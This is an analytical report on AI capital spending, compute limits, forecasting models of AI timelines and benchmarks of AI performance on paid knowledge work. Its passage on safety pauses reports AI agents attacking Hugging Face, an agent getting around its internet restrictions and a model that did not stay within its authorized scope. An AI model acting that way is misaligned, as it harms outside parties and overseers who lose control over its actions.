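Companies cannot always buy more capacity immediately, even when they have the money. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of electric power at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. If that capacity kept tripling each year, it would reach 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and 51 a year later. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, which is already below that path. If tripling continued, the 34 gigawatts added in 2028 would cost about $1.3 trillion, at $38 billion per gigawatt.

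Sites with a large grid connection, permits and electrical equipment are much harder to find than land. This helps explain why Anthropic's 1.43 gigawatts are split among five projects, the largest with 430 megawatts. Working with several developers lets Anthropic use grid connections they already control and build at all the sites at once.

Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor, now accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. Demand from AI has also caused a wider memory shortage. *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* (The Daily Upside) attributes a 22% fall in Microsoft's revenue from Windows licenses and devices partly to higher prices caused by the shortage. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft is also paying more for memory in its data centers. Some of the rise in capital spending therefore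 pays for more expensive components rather than more computing power.

A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so companies have to begin by the end of 2026 to have one ready at the end of 2028. Delays also limit spending. In its latest results, Microsoft reported third-quarter capex of $45.2 billion, below the $50 billion it had expected, because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late. It also lowered its plan for the year by $5 billion. Azure, its cloud business, still grew by 48%, so the lower spending wasn't a sign of weaker demand.

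These limits also make data centers harder to finance, because a delayed data center earns no rent while interest accumulates, and shortages raise the price of the chips that are available. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Forecasters agree that capex will grow in 2027, but they count different companies and different kinds of spending. The highest forecast, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, is from the market analysts TrendForce and includes four Chinese companies. In the bank Morgan Stanley's forecast, which comes from a headline beside 陆's article, more than half of the spending is for memory and storage.

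| Forecaster | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald (independent analyst) | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $720–740 billion (company plans) | about $1 trillion | – |
| Epoch AI (extrapolated trend) | Hyperscalers | $770 billion | over $1 trillion | – |
| Morgan Stanley (bank) | Cloud companies worldwide | – | $1.2 trillion | – |
| UBS (bank) | All AI capex | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
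| TrendForce (market analysts) | Nine American and Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | – |

TrendForce expects spending to grow 60% in 2027 and UBS expects 40%, both below the recent rate of 70%. Banks and market analysts sell advice to investors and suppliers, and they revise their figures whenever companies change their plans. TrendForce had recently raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50%, and UBS raised its totals for both 2026 and 2027 in November. Amazon and Alphabet both say they will spend considerably more in 2027 than in 2026, which gives the 2027 forecasts some support. UBS's figure for 2028 has much less support.

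If UBS is right, spending will grow by only 7% in 2028. If chips keep improving at the same rate as before and the world's stock of AI computing triples in 2026, that stock would grow about 2.4-fold in 2027 and 1.9-fold in 2028. To keep increasing their computing fourfold a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need more than 90% of the stock at the end of 2028 if they had 20% at the end of 2025, or about 70% if they had 15%. Neither share seems likely while Google, Meta and the cloud companies' other customers want the same chips. On this forecast, developers' computing would grow more slowly by 2028, even if lenders were still willing to fund it. Forecasts that extend the recent growth rate into the 2030s would need a different source of growth.

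## How forecasting models turn spending into dates

If computing grows more slowly from 2028, new capabilities should arrive later, but the length of the delay differs between forecasting models. Each model combines a spending path, a method for converting dollars into effective compute, and an estimate of how much effective compute a given capability requires. The forecast is the date when the available effective compute reaches that requirement. Early forecasters assumed a spending path, while later ones have tried to calculate it or to account for AI speeding up its own development.

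### Spending as an assumption and as a result

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report on "biological anchors" for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra took the compute requirement from biology. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs by adulthood, roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Another was all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and compared the resulting range with

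affordable effective compute = largest budget × FLOP per dollar × gain from better methods.

Cotra made the budget an explicit input, which she called willingness to spend. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of American output. Her median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

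The most expensive 2025 training runs with public cost estimates came to about half of Cotra's $1 billion, but costs have risen 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year instead of Cotra's 1.4-fold. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and methods threefold, a capability that needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run would arrive in 5.0 years with Cotra's spending growth and in 3.4 years if spending grew 3.5-fold a year. A capability that needs ten billion times the effective compute of today's largest run would take 8.4 years with the faster spending growth, and a budget that started at $500 million would have reached $18 trillion by then. For demanding capabilities, the limit on spending therefore matters more than its current growth rate. The compute requirement matters most, since the lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷.

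Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates investment instead of assuming it. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, and research on chips and software to maximize the total discounted value of consumption. Investment produces effective compute, which determines what share of work tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each. Automation raises output, and the planner reinvests some of the extra output in AI. A planner who knows that more compute will automate many more tasks has reason to invest long before the returns arrive.

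Users can make investors unsure how much compute automation requires. Investors then revise their beliefs as results come in, which may lead them to invest less at first. Users can also have the planner ignore some of the benefits that AI research brings to others. The model makes it costly to expand computing capacity quickly.

Still, the investment path chosen by *GATE*'s planner shows what would be worth spending under given assumptions, which can be far from what companies can borrow from lenders who may want a guarantee from Google or Broadcom. *GATE* also leaves out the supply of data, treats progress in methods as the same at every scale, and works with a fixed list of tasks. It is better suited to exploring how assumptions interact than to predicting a specific year.

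### A model of time horizons and compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a much simpler model that does produce dates. They start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is the multiplier for better methods, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how fast methods improve. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiment compute helps, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as methods get better. Both λ and β are positive.

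Dividing both sides of the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so A must grow at λ ÷ β times the rate of E. If experimental compute (E) grows fast enough that E^λ outpaces A^β, methods (A) improve faster until the two grow at the same rate again. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes only months at current rates, so they ignore it.

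From the first equation, the time horizon grows at the combined rate of C and A, multiplied by a factor γ. This factor is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research and development compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research and development compute.

Growth rate here means the logarithm of the yearly multiple, so halving the rate of fivefold yearly growth gives about 2.2-fold growth, the square root of five. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of time horizons.

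Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and also estimated horizons from scores on other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

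The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which uses a large budget inefficiently. After a correction based on the Chinchilla formula, the single slope explained 95% of the variation. The estimated γ is about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

The test supports the first equation for two families of models but provides no evidence for the second, in which experimental compute determines how fast methods improve. The slope gives a plausible estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.5-fold a year, which is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of about threefold. However, its 95% interval is very wide, from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

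### The forecast and a worked example

To estimate future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projection, as reported by *The Information* in September 2025, and assumed that chip performance per dollar would keep improving at the same rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its earlier rate until about 2028, then grows more slowly. Models would reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

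The delay is longer for harder milestones because models reach the easier ones while compute is still growing quickly. It is longer still if γ falls as compute rises, and the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is weak evidence that it does. With a curve that allows for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

A simpler calculation starts from 16 hours, the longest task length METR could still measure in May 2026. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings. If each doubling takes four months, models would reach that length in 13.5 months, in the summer of 2027. If compute growth fell at once from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, each doubling would take eight months, and models would reach it in 27 months, in August 2028.

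| Yearly growth of compute | Time to a one-month horizon, if doublings now take 4 months | If doublings now take 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| 3-fold | 20 months | 35 months |
| 2.2-fold | 27 months | 47 months |

The uncertainty about the present doubling time has nearly as much effect on the date as halving the growth of compute. Even with the slowdown, the four-month column gives a date earlier than 2029, which Whitfill and colleagues got by extending the old trend. The starting point is also uncertain, since the best models may already have been past 16 hours.

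### How the compute model has held up

METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but later estimates put the doubling time at three to four months. Under the model, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four would require compute to grow about 17-fold a year instead of fivefold. There is no sign of such an increase in the spending or chip figures, so something other than compute must have changed.

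Reinforcement learning may explain the acceleration, because it improved models without a matching increase in training compute. If it gave a one-time boost, horizons could return to growing in proportion to compute. Part of the acceleration may also come from the uneven difficulty that Fithian found in METR's tasks. A third possibility is that AI has started to speed up research, which would be the most damaging to the model because the model assumes this doesn't happen.

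OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since September 2025. Higher spending would bring the forecast dates forward only if it kept compute growing quickly for longer. Doubling the planned budget for every year would double OpenAI's compute but leave its annual growth rate unchanged. UBS forecasts that AI capital spending will grow by only 7% in 2028, which suggests that the slowdown in the model remains plausible.

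Adding human researchers would offset only a small part of a slowdown in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if compute growth halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the growth of time horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. AI agents, unlike human staff, can multiply a hundredfold in a year, but whether they could keep progress going during a compute slowdown depends on how much research they can do without more experiments.

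### Feedback from AI-assisted research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine this feedback. Whitfill is also one of the paper's authors, so the two models are better understood as different assumptions than as the views of rival camps. In the newer paper, better models increase research effort, more research effort improves methods, and better methods produce better models. The acceleration sustains itself, with no growth in staff or compute, if

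r × s × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, which is the growth rate of methods' efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The authors estimate that both have grown about threefold a year, so r equals 1. The number of ECI points gained when methods become e times (about 2.7 times) as efficient is c, which is 6.5 in Epoch AI's data. The proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point is s, which has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

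To estimate s, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI did not speed up engineers' work at the start. For the end, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and they think fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

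Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% per point, the loop returns about 56% of any gain, and repeated returns bring the total to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times the original gain. With training compute held constant, methods would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as they would without AI's help, or 1.4 times as fast if the true productivity gain was twofold. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic nearly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that a loop can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up.

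The comparison of 9% with 15% is sensitive to the growth estimates behind it. If methods are improving tenfold a year, as Epoch AI thinks possible, and research effort still grows threefold, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the loop's 9% would already exceed it. But AI agents have probably made research effort grow faster recently, which would lower r again.

The average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise in s. In Anthropic's surveys, staff reported a 1.25-fold speed-up in coding with a model from September 2025 and a fourfold speed-up with Mythos Preview seven months later. If the ECI rose at 15 points a year in between, the speed-up grew by about 14% per point. But the surveys asked different groups of employees, Mythos Preview was above the usual trend, and coding is only part of research. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration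 as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other measurements from the developers have also risen, but they mostly describe inputs or activity. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, and Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Over 250 working days that would be $150,000, nearly half the median pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed for research staff. This spending shows that OpenAI values the agents highly, but it does not measure how much faster the company's methods improve.

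Anthropic's comparison of decisions in AI research comes closer to measuring research quality. Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was testing its own model.

The main argument against a lasting acceleration is that agents may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute. If agents make one of them ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and even an infinite improvement in that process would only double the run's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think AI has so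 far made only the easiest improvements.

Experiments are the other possible bottleneck, and they are where the disagreement with the compute model is most direct. A million agents will spend most of their time waiting for results if researchers need more chips to test each new idea, but agents can replace some of the missing compute if they can learn enough from small experiments or careful reasoning. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used changes in the relative prices of research labor and compute to estimate how well labor can substitute for compute, but the results were inconclusive. The clearest test would be for a developer to randomly assign different amounts of staff and compute to its research teams, which would be expensive.

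Even a fast loop might mainly improve abilities whose results a program can check, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think these narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broader ones that most paid work requires. A forecast of when AI research will be automated therefore does not necessarily apply to other occupations.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

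The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes this feedback in its forecasts. Its main early milestone is the automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicts when this milestone and later ones, up to superintelligence, will arrive. In the model, projected compute, human labor and AI's own contribution determine how fast effective compute grows. The forecasters must then estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

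Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland at first based their forecasts of when the automated coder would arrive on METR's time horizons. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had thought that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

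That last change shows how much the method depends on judgment, since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to replacing a company's engineers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points to another weakness. One of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters.

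In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the requirement. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. The simplest version assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Other inputs give quite different dates.

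| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |

The lower uplifts come from a METR study whose results ranged from 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 3.6-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys. Uplift has a clearer endpoint than time horizon, but current estimates of it rely largely on engineers' self-reports.

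The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an automated coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, but they expect growth to slow soon and use a median current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

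All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo is more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because the same people chose the parameters and already had a date in mind. The AI Futures Project admits that this could have subconsciously biased the choices. Its members also disagree. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

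Spending is less visible in these forecasts than in Cotra's, but it still matters. In the model, compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly in later years, as one participant explained in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's site, so if an automated coder doesn't arrive in the next few years, it could take much longer. The August version still used compute figures from December 2025, although Halstead had since come to expect higher capital spending. The project's list of posts includes no newer timelines update as of November.

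| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 (median) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | One-month horizon at 50%, with a compute slowdown | 2033 |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | about 2032 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 (median) |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 (median) |
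| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% chance by January 2030 |

These dates are for different milestones, so they do not directly contradict each other. An automated coder, for example, might still lack the judgment to direct research. Kokotajlo expects a short gap between automating coding and automating research. Rodriguez and Cox report that his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

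### Delays from safety pauses

In 2026 developers delayed some models because of safety problems rather than a lack of money or chips. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. In September it paused more training after an agent got around its internet restrictions. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests.

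A model based on spending would not reflect a pause in training, because the company keeps paying for its chips and data centers during the pause. The AI Futures Project deliberately excludes such delays. Since August it has stated that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, without a government or anyone else slowing it down. Its dates are therefore best read as early estimates of when a capability will exist, and a company might release it to the public later still.

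The pauses of 2026 seem short compared with the other uncertainties. Two weeks is about an eighth of a doubling at a four-month doubling time, and by November a newer version of Astra was one of the two highest-scoring models on the ECI. If progress resumes at the old rate, a pause delays later milestones only by its own length, whereas slower growth in compute delays each milestone by more than the last. Repeated pauses, or a rule that training must wait for stronger safeguards, would act more like slower growth.

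## How well models do paid knowledge work

Most of the milestones in these forecasts concern coding and AI research, where a program can often check the result. Other knowledge work produces things such as client reports, floor plans and advertisements, whose quality an experienced person has to judge. Researchers have asked professionals to compare a model's work with a person's, which tests whether the model could have done the task alone. They have also measured how much models help workers, though not whether models could replace them, by timing people working with different models and following software developers who adopted AI tools.

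### Models compared with professionals

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations done mostly on computers, in nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with an example of the finished work. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a price quote in a spreadsheet.

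For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabeled work by the professional and a model, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The model's score is the share of comparisons in which the expert judged its work to be as good as the professional's or better. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, so some of the results depend on taste.

The *Remote Labor Index*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that people had already completed, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were only 11.5 hours and $200. Three evaluators compare an agent's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's files as the commissioned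 work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| | GDPval (wins and ties) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Best score at launch, October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Best score in mid-2026 | – | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The GDPval scores for the GPT-5.2 models come from Brand and Burnham (2026), *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI. Newer models appear in the company Artificial Analysis's version of the test, where an AI judge compares models with one another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Fable 5 by more than 100 Elo points on that version. Because the comparison includes no human work, it doesn't measure how often either model matches a professional.

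The latest Remote Labor Index scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 projects, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 21% for its success rate if the projects are a random sample of such work. Even 12% is far above the 2.5% score when the index launched. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly different success rate for Fable 5, 16.1%.

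Some of the increase came from better testing conditions rather than better models. At launch, agents had an hour and at most $30 of computing per project. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The comparison among the three models tested this way is therefore the clearest evidence of improvement. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50, to allow for its higher prices.

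If Fable 5 had used that whole budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The actual cost must be lower, since the testers set the limit so that few projects would reach it, but a client would also have to pay somebody to find the one result in six that is good enough.

### Why the two success rates differ

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval comparisons but completed 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. Both tests count a tie with the human as a success. The model ran at a higher reasoning setting on GDPval, but that probably explains little of the difference.

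The length of the work may not explain the difference in scores. An average Remote Labor Index project takes four times as long as a GDPval task, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the projects that took people longest. Brand and Burnham also looked at APEX-Agents, a test of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its tasks take experts only about two hours, yet the best score in February was 30%. The agent has to find what it needs in folders full of unrelated files, and the creators revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

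The kind of output seems to matter more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the result is usually text or an office document. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video, audio and 3D work, partly because evaluators have to inspect every result in a web viewer. It excludes back-end programming for this reason, although models are good at it. Neither score measures the share of knowledge work that AI can do, because this selection makes the Remote Labor Index harder than remote work as a whole, and GDPval leaves out much of the work that is difficult for models, such as tasks that rely on unwritten knowledge, specialized software or conversations with other people.

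Poor testing conditions explain less of the difference than one might expect. Brand and Burnham think the one-hour limit and missing software held models back at launch. But Claude Opus 4.5 completed only 3.75% of projects even after the testers had extended the limit and installed more software, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

Snorkel AI's newer *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers more kinds of work, with 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, all with results that a grader can verify. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, or 56 tasks, but the next three models are within four tasks of it, which is too close to rank them with confidence. Requiring verifiable results also favors the kind of work that reinforcement learning improves most.

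In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the model receives all the necessary information at the start and submits its work once. An employee usually has to find out what the client or manager wants, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions gave them less context. The Remote Labor Index is closer to a test of whether AI can replace workers, because freelancers often sell a finished project to a client they hardly know. For other jobs, Brand and Burnham expect that even if models scored almost perfectly, people would spend more time delegating and checking work, much as programmers now do with coding agents.

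Patwardhan and colleagues considered what a professional could save by trying the model first and redoing the work if the result is poor. With one attempt, the expected time is

R + (1 − w) × H,

where R is the time needed to review the model's work, w is the chance that it is good enough, and H is the time the professional would need without it. Suppose review takes an hour of a seven-hour task. At GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%, the professional would need 2.8 hours on average, a saving of 60%. At Fable 5's 15.8%, the average would be 6.9 hours, which saves almost nothing. A success rate far below 50% can still be worthwhile when review is quick, but the calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every serious mistake.

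### Work that people have to see or hear

Mazeika and colleagues examined about 400 evaluations from the launch. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one problem. An agent might submit an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or show a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

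In image and sound work, agents sometimes matched freelancers at designing logos and advertisements, making sound effects, and separating a singer's voice from the music. The finished product in these jobs can often be a single picture or recording. Agents did worse when several files had to be consistent with each other, a video had to run for minutes, or the client needed an editable 3D object.

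Part of the problem was the tools agents used to produce their work. In one of the launch setups, agents made videos with a preview version of Google's Veo 3, and the videos had that model's faults, such as badly rendered text. A better video generator could raise the automation rate for video projects even if the language model stayed the same.

Better image generation can also hide a failure. One project required a measured floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to see this. Fable 5 did better on the same project, but the Center for AI Safety judges that a client would still have rejected its work.

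Checking such work is hard for AI too. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens the files in the right programs, and adjusted it to match human decisions about earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with the 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively, that people had passed. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but a company that relied on it to approve work would accept more bad projects than good ones.

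GPT-5's work on GDPval improved without further training when it was prompted to check its files. It had left black squares in more than half of the PDF files it made, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling it to turn its pages into images and inspect them. GPT-5 could already interpret images, but it had checked its work this way in only 15% of runs. With the prompt, it did so in 97%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and the model's success rate against professionals rose by five percentage points. The remaining errors suggest that making good slides takes more than noticing formatting problems.

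### Time horizons outside software

If longer projects on the Remote Labor Index are no harder for models, it is unclear what a time horizon for general knowledge work would mean. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used published scores from nine benchmarks to examine how far METR's findings about software extend to other fields. METR had only an overall score for some benchmarks, so it assumed that success on them fell with task length at the same rate as on its own tasks.

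| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | doubled every 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | doubled about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful estimate | – |

METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind software. A fifty-fold difference in task length is 5.6 doublings, which would take 23 months at one doubling every four months. If that lag has lasted, models will handle tasks of an hour or two on a computer screen by about early 2027. The evidence for the trend is thin because it comes from only two benchmarks. On one of them, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its creators examined, and a fault like that can be fixed quickly.

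Length can be a poor measure of how hard a task is for a model. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question does not grow with the length of the video. Length may also be a poor measure of difficulty for many design and audio projects. The Center for AI Safety reports that current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

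METR expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a forecast of when models will reach a one-month horizon in software does not predict when they will be able to do a month's work in architecture or film. It also notes that the benchmarks barely cover management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### What training compute adds to a worker's output

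Benchmarks rank models but don't measure how much a better model is worth to the person using it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) measured this in an experiment where 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 models trained with different amounts of compute. A tenfold increase in training compute raised the translators' speed by 12.3%, their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and their earnings per minute by 16.1%. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

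A second experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), is closer to general office work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers revised reports, analyzed data or made slides and project schedules, again with one of 13 models or none. Each task took 26 minutes on average and paid $15, plus another $15 if an experienced professional graded the result at least 5 out of 7.

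Access to any model raised basic earnings per minute by 81% and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. Including the bonus for good grades, earnings per minute rose by 146%, but that figure depends on how large Merali made the bonus.

Using a better model saved much less time than using any model in the first place. Each year of progress reduced the time for a task by about 8%. Ten times the training compute reduced it by about 6%, or a minute and a half on an average task. If chip prices and methods stayed the same, a developer would have to spend $400 million on a training run instead of $40 million to save each worker that minute and a half per task. This could still be an excellent investment if millions of workers used the model.

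To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, Merali assumed that training compute had grown about sixfold a year. That growth explains 4.8 percentage points of the 8.3% total yearly improvement. He attributes the other 3.5 points to algorithmic progress, a category that also includes users learning to work with the models. He reports the split as 56% compute and 44% algorithmic progress in one place and as 58% and 42% in another.

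The data don't support such an exact split. The yearly trend is statistically significant, but the compute estimate is not (p ≈ 0.31). That corresponds to a 95% interval from a 16% reduction in time to a 6% increase, so compute could account for all of the improvement or none of it. The estimate also appears to come from comparing models by compute without holding release date constant. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate may include some of the gain from methods.

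When models did the analytical and writing tasks alone in Merali's experiment, their quality grades rose by half a point for every tenfold increase in compute. The best models scored above 6, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. Yet people who used a model averaged about 4.3 however good the model was. They improved the weakest models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. Merali concludes that users brought the work closer to their own standard. They had a financial reason to leave the best models' answers unchanged, since those answers would usually have earned the bonus. Some participants may have written worse instructions than the researchers did, or lacked the expertise to recognize a good answer.

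The result might not hold for other kinds of work. Translators, for example, produced better work with larger models, perhaps because they could easily compare a draft with the original. Still, the 2025 experiment suggests that studies of assistance can underestimate what a model could do alone. They can also overestimate it, because a person may correct mistakes that would otherwise have reached the client.

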